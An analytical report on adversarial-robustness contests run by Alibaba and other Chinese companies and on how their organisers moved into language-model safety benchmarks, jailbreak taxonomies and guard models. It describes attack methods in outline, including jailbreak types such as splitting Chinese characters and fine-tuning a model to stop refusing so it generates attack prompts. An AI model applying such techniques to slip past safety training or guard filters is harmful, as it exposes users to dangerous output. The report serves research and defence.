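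Zhong and colleagues concede that their improvements don't match those of the best methods that change the model or its training. They point out that their task was harder, because it combined attacks with corruptions, and that a dataset of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information about clean and altered images. A more basic handicap is that a submitted dataset can't change as the model learns. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current version of the model at every step, whereas a submitted dataset contains attacks on older models. Once the new model has learned to resist those, nothing in the data exposes its remaining weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues suggest combining better data with better training methods, which the contest rules didn't allow.

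### The cost on clean images

Both papers show a trade-off between accuracy on clean pictures and accuracy on altered ones. Zhong and colleagues tested six networks. These are their results for ResNet50 and for MobileNetV2, which improved least on adversarial images:

| Network and test images | Original CIFAR-10 | Their dataset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, clean | 98.64% | 92.75% | −5.89 |
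| ResNet50, adversarial | 32.73% | 60.52% | +27.79 |
| ResNet50, corrupted | 55.12% | 83.36% | +28.24 |
| MobileNetV2, clean | 90.91% | 84.74% | −6.17 |
| MobileNetV2, adversarial | 43.25% | 46.99% | +3.74 |
| MobileNetV2, corrupted | 56.67% | 72.58% | +15.91 |

They write that accuracy on both kinds of altered image rose by more than 20%, but measured in percentage points, this isn't true of MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. It lost about as much accuracy on clean images as ResNet50 but gained much less on altered ones.

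One explanation is limited capacity. *Synergy-of-Experts*, a 2022 paper with a co-author at Alibaba, notes that a robust model has to give the same answer for every small variation of a picture, which is often more than a single network can learn. The network then becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures. This would affect small networks most, although one such network is weak evidence.

With ResNet50, the new dataset lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 5.89 points and raises it on altered ones by about 28, so it produces more correct answers overall only if at least about 17% of the pictures are altered. In the second test set, about 95% were. On a shopping site where most listings are honest, the share could easily be below 17%, and training on the original data would then produce fewer errors overall. A platform might still prefer the robust model if missing a disguised counterfeit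 does much more harm than misreading an honest photograph.

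## What the series shows about robustness research at Chinese technology companies

In 2017, two years before Alibaba's first challenge, Google Brain ran a contest at the NIPS conference with the same three tracks: non-targeted attack, targeted attack and defence. Kurakin and colleagues received 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences for the final. They ran every attack on 5,000 secret images and tested every defence on the altered images. An attack scored a point each time it fooled a defence, and a defence scored a point for each correct answer. Judging by the raw scores, 145 attacks and 105 defences counted, so the final took about 76 million classifications.

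Alibaba kept Google's tasks but changed the scoring. Google's organisers limited the perturbation in each batch of images to 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels, and gave every successful attack within that limit the same score. Alibaba deducted points for every change, so attacks had to be small as well as successful. Alibaba's organisers also chose the classifiers that contestants attacked, whereas Google had contestants compete directly against one another.

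Both contests ranked defences by an average, which can hide a serious weakness. TSAIL, the Tsinghua laboratory that later helped run Alibaba's series, won Google's defence track with an average accuracy of 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against the attack that worked best on it. The defence in 24th place averaged 87.2% and never fell below 53.6% against any attack. Real attackers copy whatever works, so a platform might be safer with the lower-ranked model.

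In its announcement, Alibaba contrasted its shopping images with the data in "previous competitions" but did not name those competitions or credit Google. The resemblance to Google's format is unlikely to be chance, though, because that format had reached China the year before. CAAD, the 2018 contest in which a feature-denoising network won the defence track, was part of the hacking event GeekPwn. Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain directed CAAD with Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, according to TechNode's *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018), a sponsored article. GeekPwn (2018) lists a team called USTC-ALIBABA among the prize-winners at CAAD's live event in Shanghai in October 2018, less than four months before Alibaba's own challenge was due to start. It is unclear whether anyone on the team worked for Alibaba Security.

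Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, describe CAAD's rules as "nearly identical" to those of Google's 2017 contest, and explain that the 2017 contestants had to publish their code, so everyone could build on it. Their team won both attack tracks. They first tried TSAIL's winning attack from 2017, shortened to fit a tighter time limit, and it fooled TSAIL's own winning defence on 69.9% of 1,000 test images. They then used a pre-trained neural network that turns any photograph into an adversarial example. It made changes of up to 16 brightness levels, and they doubled these because the new limit was 32. This fooled the TSAIL defence every time. The higher limit helped, but a defence that had looked excellent in 2017 was still of little use a year later.

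Google and Alibaba gave different reasons for their contests. Kurakin and colleagues called robustness an important part of AI safety, because attackers might one day use similar weaknesses to take control of very powerful systems. Alibaba wrote about the security of systems companies already used.

### Who did the work at Baidu, Tencent and Ant Group

Baidu, the Chinese search company, worked on robustness in at least two places. One was X-Lab, a security research team that built the open-source toolkit AdvBox. *Advbox* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020) describes the toolkit's six attacks and six defences, and its support for six machine-learning frameworks, including Baidu's own. The toolkit can also attack commercial cloud services and face recognition models. A companion tool, Perceptron, tests the robustness of classifiers and detectors to noise, blur, rotation and bad weather. The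 team also designed a "Stealth T-shirt", whose printed pattern hid the wearer from an open-source detector, and demonstrated it at the hacker conference Defcon China.

The other place was Baidu Research in Sunnyvale, California, where Zhang and Wang, in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, adapted adversarial training to object detectors. Training a detector involves two losses, one for naming objects and one for placing boxes. Zhang and Wang found that their gradients often disagree, which makes it harder to build good adversarial examples for training. They therefore kept the two attacks apart:

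1. Alter a training image with a one-step attack on the naming loss.
2. Alter the same image with a one-step attack on the box loss.
3. Keep the version that gives the higher total loss, and train the detector on it.

Under PGD attacks with a budget of 8 brightness levels, an ordinary detector's accuracy fell towards zero as the number of steps increased. Detectors trained against either of the two losses stayed more accurate.

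Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, had several groups too. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a physical adversarial example that made a Tesla turn on its wipers, which the car controls by detecting wet weather in camera images. The lab also tricked the car's lane recognition and took over the steering wheel by a separate method, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*. Tesla fixed the steering flaw but called the adversarial attack unrealistic, saying a driver can override Autopilot at any time.

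Another group, Tencent AI Lab, worked with Tsinghua on face recognition. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) presents an attack that needs only the system's final decision, not its gradients or confidence scores. An attacker can therefore use it against a face check that simply accepts or rejects people. The researchers also used it successfully on a real-world system.

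The evidence on Ant Group is thinner and mostly later. Ant's security laboratory, along with Baidu and Huawei, contributed to the Cloud Security Alliance Greater China Region's *AI 安全白皮书* ("AI security white paper", 2023). *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* ("AI security framework", 2020), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, describes Morse, an Ant product that lets companies run joint calculations, for instance to assess credit risk, without showing each other their data. Morse protects privacy but does not make a model harder to fool. These sources are not a good basis for judging Ant's robustness research before 2022.

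| Group | Type of department | Work | Form of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Security | Security | Contests with Tsinghua | Contests, papers |
| Baidu X-Lab | Security | AdvBox and Perceptron | Open tools, talks |
| Baidu Research | Research | Adversarial training for detectors | Paper |
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | Security | Attacks on Tesla Autopilot | Public report |
| Tencent AI Lab, with Tsinghua | Research | Attack on face recognition | Paper |
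| Ant Security Lab | Security | AI security guidance, later a contest | White paper, contest |

### Security departments and risk control

Most of these groups belonged to security departments. X-Lab's engineers appeared at the security conference Black Hat as staff of Baidu Security. One of them was Yang Wang, the maintainer of AdvBox (Black Hat, *Yang Wang*, 2020). Tencent set up another group, Tencent Zhuque Lab, under its Security Platform Department in 2019. That lab now works on the security of language models and AI agents and has released an open-source tool for testing them.

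Risk control, the work of stopping fraud and abuse, is a narrower field. Alibaba Security works in it, and Ant's laboratory probably does too, but X-Lab and Keen Lab do not. The work of those two labs resembled traditional hacking research, in which a team finds a flaw in a product, demonstrates it at a conference and, in Keen Lab's case, reports it to the manufacturer. This may explain why they produced striking demonstrations while Alibaba built leaderboards. Fraud teams deal with large numbers of attempts and care about the share that gets through, which most of the contests also measured.

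Zhang and Wang's work is the clearest exception to the pattern of security departments doing this research, because they worked in a research laboratory and tested their method on academic datasets. Tencent AI Lab's work is another exception. Both groups wrote academic papers, so anyone who read only conference proceedings would underestimate how much security departments did.

### How closely the work followed the business

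Much of the research dealt with things the companies sold or had to police. Alibaba's rounds on faces, abusive text, certificates and logos correspond to checks that a shopping platform needs. Goodman and Hao of Baidu gave a conference talk in 2019 about attacking commercial services that detect pornographic images. Baidu was also developing self-driving cars, and in 2018 its security team showed that a specially made picture on the back of a car could hide that car from a self-driving vehicle's detector. Black Hat's *Tao Wei* lists a talk on such physical attacks by X-Lab's chief security scientist. The state institute's framework reports that by October 2020 Baidu's driverless taxi service was open to the public in Beijing and received more than 2,600 ride requests in a single day.

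Keen Lab's research on Tesla is an exception to this pattern. Autopilot was another company's product, and a car's wipers have no obvious connection with Tencent's messaging or payment services. The work probably did more for the lab's reputation than for any Tencent service.

Alibaba's own series also moved away from its business. Alibaba started with product photographs for commercial reasons, but most of the documented later rounds used public photo collections. One of these was CIFAR-10, which includes pictures of frogs and lorries that a shopping site has no need to classify. Many of the later choices seem to follow academic convention.

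### What universities supplied

Alibaba depended heavily on universities. Dong and colleagues list 15 members of the leading teams in the white-box track, and all 15 gave a university or the Chinese Academy of Sciences as their affiliation. Tsinghua supplied the attack library and many of the target models. Tencent AI Lab likewise wrote its face recognition paper with members of the Tsinghua group that helped run Alibaba's series, including Yinpeng Dong and Jun Zhu.

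AdvBox also drew on outside research, although everyone credited on the paper worked at Baidu. Its six attacks all came from researchers outside the company, and the team based that part of the toolkit on Foolbox, from the University of Tübingen in Germany. Baidu's contribution was to make known methods work with more frameworks and to apply them to cloud services, faces and clothing.

Zhang and Wang are harder to explain away because both worked at Baidu and they developed a new method instead of packaging existing ones. Even so, Wang had learned some of this work alongside academics. Kurakin and colleagues list a Jianyu Wang of Baidu Research, alongside three members from Johns Hopkins University, on the team that came second in Google's defence track.

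Companies could also get academic methods by hiring academics. X-Lab's Tao Wei, for example, had been an associate professor at Peking University before joining Baidu, according to the entry *Liu Yan (Dou Goodman)* in InfoconDB, a directory of security conferences.

### Published attacks and deployed defences

The companies published many attacks. Besides the Tesla and face recognition work, *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (Hao, 2020) showed how adversarial examples made on one model could fool a cloud image classifier. Most documented rounds of Alibaba's series also required contestants to produce attacks. Descriptions of defences that a company had put into use are much rarer.

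According to the state institute's framework, Baidu used AdvBox in its self-driving system, Apollo, to check and harden models, detect adversarial examples and carry out formal verification (proving mathematically that no change within a given limit can alter a model's answer). However, the framework gives no test results, and Goodman and colleagues don't mention formal verification in their paper on AdvBox, so it is hard to tell how much protection Baidu's cars had. Baidu also offered a robustness testing service that added noise, blur, fog and frost to a customer's images, but testing alone doesn't protect a model.

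TextShield, the text-filter defence by Li and colleagues, is a better counterexample from Alibaba. Outsiders could learn how it worked and which product it was meant for.

A fair count of published attacks and deployed defences is probably impossible. Publishing an attack on another company's product brings credit and has little downside, especially once the manufacturer has fixed the flaw, whereas publishing a defence shows attackers what they have to get around. A company might therefore publish nothing either because it has excellent defences to protect or because it has none. The pattern is real, but it is weak evidence of how well these companies protected their own systems.

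### What the contests gave Alibaba

The contest reports don't show whether Alibaba later hired any contestants, because they give only the affiliations contestants had at the time. Recruitment is still an obvious reason to run a contest, and Alibaba certainly learned the names of capable people and saw their code.

Alibaba also got outside testing, though mostly of other people's models. The contests tested academic defences or standard designs such as ResNet-50. Even in the 2019 challenge, which used product photographs, nothing suggests that the targets were the filters that screened real listings. Alibaba could have run the white-box contestants' code on its own classifiers afterwards, but it isn't known whether it did.

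The clearest benefit was academic standing, since the series gave a corporate security department a place at five well-known conferences in three years. Five Alibaba employees co-wrote each report on the CVPR tracks. The report on the unrestricted track, by Chen and colleagues, also has co-authors from KAIST in South Korea and the University of Waterloo. An internal test of Alibaba's filters would not have produced papers with co-authors like these.

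Tsinghua also benefited, and it could continue its robustness research without Alibaba. Dong, Zhu and three co-authors published *Competition on robust deep learning* (2023) in the Chinese journal *National Science Review*. The five were affiliated with several universities and public research institutes but not with Alibaba, and Chinese government grants paid for the work.

### From pixels to patches, prompts and poisoned data

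In 2022, Tsinghua and RealAI ran a new contest with two state bodies, the Zhongguancun Laboratory and China's emergency response team for industrial control systems. Alibaba was not an organiser. *Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest's three tracks, which covered deepfakes, autonomous driving and face recognition.

The driving and face tracks still involved adversarial examples, but the leading teams used visible patches instead of faint noise. In the driving track, Dong and colleagues used videos from the simulator Carla, so a patch had to work in a moving scene, whereas Alibaba's object-detection contestants had fitted their patches to single photographs. In the deepfake track, teams had to analyse existing fakes, for example by identifying the method used to make them.

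Ant Group's Global AI Defense Challenge of 2024 moved further from pixel-based attacks. In one track, contestants had to make image generators produce harmful pictures, using techniques that PR Newswire lists as "target hijacking, scenario embedding, and logical nesting". These techniques change the wording of a request, so a limit on pixel changes does not apply. The other track, on forged financial certificates, continued a subject from the fifth round of Alibaba's series. Contestants received more than a million fake samples, over 300 times as many as in that round. The organisers included Ant's security laboratory, Alibaba Cloud and Tsinghua, so some of the institutions behind Alibaba's series were still involved.

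By 2026, small perturbations had disappeared from at least one contest altogether. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *2026 第二届大学生人工智能安全竞赛* (2026), the guide to a national-style contest for university students, sets three tasks, in which contestants improve a piece of defensive code:

- **Poisoning detection.** The platform corrupts a random share of a training dataset, for example 10%, and the contestant's program has to find the corrupted items.
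- **Defence against model inversion.** An attacker queries a model repeatedly and tries to reconstruct its training data, and the program has to prevent this.
- **Watermark detection.** The platform trains a model to leave a hidden mark in its output, and the program has to extract the mark.

The attack in the first task happens before the model is in use. The guide's example is an inspection drone that mistakes a mark painted on a pylon for a landing pad and flies into a power line, because an attacker has poisoned its training data. The mark can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, since the model has learned the wrong response to it. Inversion concerns the privacy of the people in the training data, and watermarking concerns the ownership of the model, so neither involves wrong answers.

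The scoring has some of the weaknesses of Alibaba's formulas. In the poisoning task, a team's mark depends on the share of corrupted items it correctly identifies, and the guide includes no penalty for false alarms. On a literal reading, a program that flags every item would earn full marks but leave the developer with no data to train on. The guide also doesn't require the protected model in the inversion task to remain accurate, so a model could score well by giving random answers, which reveal very little about its training data.

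## What passed into Alibaba's work on language-model safety

From 2024, several people from the contests worked on the safety of language models, the systems behind chatbots. The usual attack on such a model is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make it produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are related to adversarial examples, since both are designed to make a model fail. There is strong evidence that people moved from the contests to language-model safety, weak evidence that software carried over, and mixed evidence that methods did.

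### Organisers and contestants on later papers

Four later papers list authors who also appear in the contest records. *S-Eval* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents an automated safety test for language models, built by researchers at Alibaba and Zhejiang University. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit for robust image classifiers. *Strata-Sword* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks by difficulty, and *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard model, which checks a language model's input and output.

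| Person | Role in the contests | EasyRobust | S-Eval | Strata-Sword | YuFeng-XGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui Xue | Organiser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yuefeng Chen | Organiser | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Xiaofeng Mao | Organiser | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yuan He | Organiser | No | No | No | No |
| Xiaojun Jia | Contestant (logos) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Xingxing Wei | Contestant (object detection, logos) | No | No | Yes | No |

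Jia and Wei, whose team came second in the logo round, wrote *Strata-Sword* with Xue and ten others. They had already worked with the organisers. The paper cites a 2024 paper on jailbreaks by Jia, Chen and others, and a 2025 paper on models that handle both images and text by Wei, Chen, Xue and others.

Alibaba therefore went on working with at least two people who had done well in its contests, though it may not have hired them. *Strata-Sword* appeared under the name of a group called Alibaba AAIG, but Wei had competed while at Beihang University, and academics often co-write company papers without leaving their posts. It is also unclear how AAIG relates to Alibaba Security.

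Yinpeng Dong and Jun Zhu, organisers from Tsinghua, also moved into language-model safety. They co-wrote a paper on STAIR, a method for making language models safer by having them reason about risks. Ranjie Duan, the second author of *Strata-Sword*, worked on STAIR too. Dong co-wrote another paper on RealSafe, a safer version of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### A toolkit for image models

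EasyRobust is the most direct continuation of the contests' subject. It contains more than 20 trained models and 27 methods for making image classifiers robust. The paper is from 2025, but the methods date from about 2022 or earlier, so the toolkit probably came out of work Alibaba did during the contests or soon after.

Only five of the 27 methods protect against adversarial attacks. The others help with natural changes, such as blur, unusual backgrounds, or sketches in place of photographs. The test set for the AAAI round likewise consisted mostly of common corruptions.

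Two of the five methods came from Mao's team. For Robust Vision Transformer, the team redesigned the vision transformer, choosing changes that improved its scores on several robustness tests. Discrete adversarial training converts a picture into a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, like the words in a sentence, and applies adversarial training to the tokens instead of the pixels. Mao and colleagues list both methods as useful against attacks and natural changes.

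Their most robust model, a transformer called Swin-B, correctly classified 75.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 47.4% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255. ResNet-101, an older convolutional network they also trained adversarially, reached 69.5% and 41.0%. The best models on RobustBench are now considerably more robust.

The toolkit includes AutoAttack and PGD but none of the winning attacks from the white-box track, although Tsinghua had added those attacks to its own leaderboard, ARES-Bench. Xue, Chen and Mao had all been organisers, so they knew about the attacks. The toolkit handles only image classification, so its code is of no direct use against jailbreaks.

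### Writing attacks automatically

Contestants had relied on programs such as PGD to find attacks on image classifiers. Yuan and colleagues also wanted to automate the work, and they trained a language model to write the tests:

1. Fine-tune Qwen-14B-Chat, one of Alibaba's own models, on examples of risky prompts, so that it stops refusing to write them.
2. Have it write prompts for each of 102 risks, using a definition of the risk, background material from the web or older prompts that need rewriting.
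3. Remove near-duplicates, along with prompts that several other models already handle safely.
4. Have the model turn each remaining prompt into ten attack prompts, one for each of ten known types of jailbreak.

This produced 20,000 basic prompts and 200,000 attack prompts, in Chinese and English. The special training was necessary because OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 80% of the team's requests for prompts about crime, and only 12.3% of all the requests led to a usable prompt. The original Qwen model never refused, but only 19.0% of its output was usable, compared with 82.8% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's prompts were also harder to handle safely. On average, five language models responded safely to 63.1% of them, compared with 75.1% of GPT-4's.

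The third step deliberately makes the test harder. The program discards a prompt if the other models' responses have an average safety score of at least 0.95. If four models score 1.0 and a fifth scores 0.7, the average is 0.94 and the prompt stays. As expected, nearly every model scored lower on S-Eval than on four other benchmarks. The wider spread of scores is more useful than the lower scores because it makes the models easier to tell apart. Most models were safe at least 95% of the time on AdvBench, an older benchmark, but their English scores on S-Eval ranged from 34.2% for a model by the French company Mistral to 87.6% for Baidu's ErnieBot.

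S-Eval's generator, however, imitates kinds of attack that people have already invented, rather than searching for a particular model's weaknesses as PGD does, and every model gets the same prompts. A high score therefore means that a model handles familiar attacks, but a determined attacker might still find a new one.

In *Position*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic and ETH Zurich, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a general problem. No formula measures harm, so programs that search for jailbreaks usually pursue a substitute goal, such as making a response begin with words of agreement. These programs often produce gibberish, and people still find the strongest attacks. The paper's main evidence that people do better is from 2024, and automated attackers may have improved since.

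### Published tests in place of hidden ones

The contest organisers had kept target models or test images secret, but Alibaba's researchers published the prompts of both S-Eval and Strata-Sword. This lets others check their results, but developers can also train models on the prompts, deliberately or by accident. Yuan and colleagues address this in S-Eval by generating new prompts as models improve, while Strata-Sword is a fixed set of 700 prompts.

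Zhao and colleagues sorted 15 types of attack into three levels by how much reasoning a model needs to recognise the harmful request. The request is stated openly at the first level, takes one or two steps of reasoning to recognise at the second, and requires longer reasoning or specialist knowledge at the third. Some of the hardest attacks use features of Chinese, including the way characters break into parts. People also split characters this way to get abuse past text filters.

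The table shows average attack success rates. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they give a final response.

| Models | Language | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, without reasoning | English | 23.8% | 30.6% | 64.4% |
| Open, without reasoning | Chinese | 28.3% | 40.7% | 70.1% |
| Open, with reasoning | English | 4.5% | 10.8% | 48.2% |
| Open, with reasoning | Chinese | 4.3% | 16.1% | 35.3% |
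| Commercial | English | 0.2% | 5.8% | 30.2% |
| Commercial | Chinese | 0.8% | 12.2% | 28.7% |

Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. Commercial models almost never complied with an open request, but the hardest attacks worked nearly a third of the time, which a benchmark with only open requests would have missed.

Zhao and colleagues write that further training made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model safer in English but less safe in Chinese. However, the "before" figures they quote, 27.71% and 19.67%, are mistakenly taken from the 14-billion-parameter version in their table. With the correct figures, the attack success rate fell in both languages, from 31.6% to 16.0% in English and from 26.1% to 24.0% in Chinese. The improvement was still much smaller in Chinese, which supports their advice to consider each language in safety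 training.

### Attacks as training data

*Oyster-I* (2025), also from Alibaba AAIG, applies the basic idea of adversarial training to language models. Its developers trained a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model on 33,170 examples, of which 2,200 were jailbreaks and most of the rest were ordinary risky questions. The developers wanted the models to offer safe help where possible instead of refusing outright, because many people who ask risky questions are worried or misinformed and mean no harm.

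The jailbreaks made up about 7% of the data and didn't change as the models were trained. Contestants in the AAAI round had also been limited to fixed data.

Even so, the models became much better at resisting Strata-Sword's attacks. The share of safe responses rose from 76.3% to 92.5% for the Qwen model and from 65.9% to 90.8% for the DeepSeek model. Their general performance suffered less than that of image classifiers usually does under adversarial training. The Qwen model's average score on general tasks rose from 82.8 to 84.2, because a gain in mathematics and programming outweighed a three-point loss in understanding. The DeepSeek model's average fell from 82.2 to 80.7.

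*Oyster-I* describes the Qwen version as the most robust open model against these jailbreaks, but its score of 92.54 is only slightly above RealSafe's 92.33. The scores weight each level and language equally, although the hardest English level has twice as many prompts as any other. Weighting every prompt equally reverses the order, because about 65 attacks succeeded against Oyster-I and 63 against RealSafe. A similar scoring choice could change the ranking in the AAAI round.

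The same group built both Strata-Sword and Oyster-I, one of the models tested on it. It is unclear whether the 2,200 jailbreaks used to train Oyster-I included any of Strata-Sword's 15 attack types. If they did, the results are weaker evidence of how Oyster-I would handle a new type of attack.

### Who decides what is harmful?

A program can check an image classifier's answer against a label, but no such label exists for whether a paragraph of advice is harmful. The organisers of the unrestricted track faced a milder version of this problem and asked five people to grade every successful picture. Alibaba's language-model researchers mostly used another language model to do the grading.

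The judge for S-Eval is a second fine-tuned Qwen model, which outputs a verdict, a score and an explanation. Yuan and colleagues trained it on 100,000 question-and-response pairs that GPT-4 had labelled and specialists had corrected. They compared its verdicts with human ones on 2,000 responses. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses, was 92.2% in Chinese and 88.2% in English, compared with 78.0% and 72.4% for GPT-4 Turbo. All the responses came from a smaller Qwen model, so the judge may be less accurate on text from unrelated models.

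The judge apparently also helped select the test prompts, which can compound its errors. If it wrongly flags a harmless response, the prompt looks riskier and is more likely to stay in the test. It may then wrongly flag the tested models' responses to that prompt too.

Oyster-I's developers used another Qwen model, QwQ-32B, as the judge and had people check it. The people and the model both rated how safe a response was and how willing the user would be to come back. The constructive score combines safety with willingness to return, so a safe but unhelpful response scores zero and a harmful one can score below zero.

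| Model | Safe responses, judge | Safe responses, people | Constructive score, judge | Constructive score, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Oyster-I, from Qwen3-14B | 97.9% | 95.0% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| RealSafe | 95.0% | 94.0% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 93.7% | 89.0% | 0.61 | 0.50 |

QwQ-32B had also helped to prepare Oyster-I's training data. Rando and colleagues warn against such overlap because a defence that resembles the judge can score well without being safe. The human ratings suggest that the overlap didn't create the improvement, since they showed a larger gain over the original model than the judge's scores did. But the judge scored GPT-5 above Oyster-I, while human raters scored them equally. The raters also thought users would be slightly less willing to return to Oyster-I than to the original model.

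What counts as harm remains open to dispute even when a judge has been checked against people. In one *Oyster-I* example, a user asks how to avoid hiring people from the Chinese province of Henan without making it obvious. A DeepSeek model's response recommended asking for specific local experience, among other things, and counted as unsafe. The Oyster-I response stated that regional discrimination is illegal, then recommended asking for a particular dialect where local clients speak it, and counted as safe. The first response openly helps the user get around the law, while the second offers a requirement that may be legitimate. But either requirement could exclude the same applicants, and another judge might have rejected both responses.

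### A guard model for shopping sites and chatbots

YuFeng-XGuard is the closest of these projects to the content filters that Alibaba already ran. It reads a prompt, a response or both, and first outputs a code for "safe" or for one of 28 risks. An operator can set a separate threshold for each risk:

unsafe if s_c ≥ τ_c

Here c is the risk the model predicts, s_c is the probability it assigns to that risk, and τ_c is the operator's threshold. If the model outputs "medicine" with a probability of 0.7, the text passes if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.6. As with a face check, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

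After giving its verdict, the model can add an explanation. Lin and colleagues write that these explanations expose the model's underlying reasoning, but an explanation produced after the verdict can't have influenced it. When they had the model explain first, without further training, its verdicts were slightly less accurate. They kept the verdict-first order, which is faster, for the released model.

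Operators can add rules to the guard in ordinary language without retraining it. Lin and colleagues tested this on an e-commerce task with new rules, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. The guard caught 84% of violations, and 99% of the texts it flagged broke a rule. A much larger Qwen model that reasoned before deciding caught 91%, but needed more computation. The guard did worse when the scope of an existing rule changed, with only 65% of its flags correct. It could help with a listing whose text advertises counterfeits, but it processes only text, so it can't detect a disguised logo in a photograph.

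On general tests, Lin and colleagues report the highest average F1 scores for both prompts and responses. One of the test sets is S-Eval, whose list of risks the guard also uses and several of whose authors worked on both projects. Leaving it out changes the result for responses:

| Test sets | YuFeng-XGuard | Best rival | Name of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, all ten sets | 82.8 | 79.4 | PolyGuard |
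| Prompts, without S-Eval | 81.7 | 78.7 | Qwen3Guard, loose setting |
| Responses, all seven sets | 85.7 | 83.6 | Qwen3Guard, strict setting |
| Responses, without S-Eval | 84.9 | 85.9 | Qwen3Guard, loose setting |

The guard also does well on jailbreak prompts, with an average F1 of 97.6 on three sets, compared with 94.2 for PolyGuard. These are also fixed attacks, and Lin and colleagues accept that new or adaptive ones may get through. They have released the model, so an attacker could study it and use its gradients, as a test modelled on the white-box track would require.

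### Attacks without a budget

Most of the image rounds limited how much an attacker could change a picture or penalized larger changes, which helped to preserve the picture's meaning. Rando and colleagues explain that jailbreaks have no natural equivalent, because a chatbot shouldn't give instructions for a bomb whatever the prompt contains. The attacker therefore has no meaning to preserve and may write anything. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model.

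Without a budget, it is harder to compare results and to decide what counts as an attack. For example, a model that repeats an attacker's harmful text on request has produced harmful text, but the attacker already had it. Strata-Sword's three levels are Alibaba's nearest substitute for a budget, but they label attacks without limiting them. Researchers might also disagree about how many steps of reasoning a prompt requires.

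Rando and colleagues also discuss several replies to their own argument, including that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones. Brown and colleagues made a similar case against pixel budgets in 2018, and the unrestricted track was an attempt to act on it. However, studying more realistic problems makes measurement weaker. In the white-box track, six teams using different methods measured almost the same average robustness, which made the figure believable. None of Alibaba's tests of language models offers a comparable check.

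Another reply is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent, because some outputs are never acceptable and the defender needn't preserve a correct answer for every input. Rando and colleagues respond that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

In practice, layers of protection such as guard models may lower the risk enough even if no layer is reliable. Rando and colleagues agree that these layers protect users but worry that complicated, secret systems are harder to test. YuFeng-XGuard avoids part of that problem because outsiders can examine it, though an operator may still keep its thresholds and other filters secret.

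The last reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Strata-Sword's results broadly fit this view, but it uses fixed prompts, so it measures only how models handle typical attacks. Rando and colleagues doubt that protection against the worst attacks has improved much. They recommend that researchers who want to advance the science study narrower problems with clear rules, as the field once did with pixel budgets, and that others demonstrate attacks that could do real harm.

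### Did the contests lead to this work?

The shared authors make some influence plausible but don't establish it. Xue led a large AI team, so Xue's name on a paper doesn't show how much of the method came from earlier projects. A statement by Xue, Chen or Mao about where their methods came from would be better evidence, but it is unclear whether any of them has made one.

The papers credit other sources. Yuan and colleagues built their list of risks from government policies, companies' content rules and research in sociology and criminology. Lin and colleagues present their guard as a successor to models such as Meta's Llama Guard.

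The guard model is at least as likely to have come from Alibaba's earlier text filters as from the contests. Jinfeng Li, the lead author of *TextShield*, which described a defence for Alibaba's moderation service, co-wrote *S-Eval* and is the contact author of *YuFeng-XGuard*. Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen3Guard, the rival that did better on responses once S-Eval was left out. Lin and colleagues list ten authors for Qwen3Guard, none of whom is among the four contest organisers.

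The clearest sign that the competitions' method carried over is BreakShell, one of three jailbreak test sets that Lin and colleagues used. They credit it to the 2025 Global AI Security Challenge, which Alibaba ran. If contestants wrote those attacks, Alibaba again used a competition to collect attacks from outsiders, and this time its researchers tested their own guard model on them.
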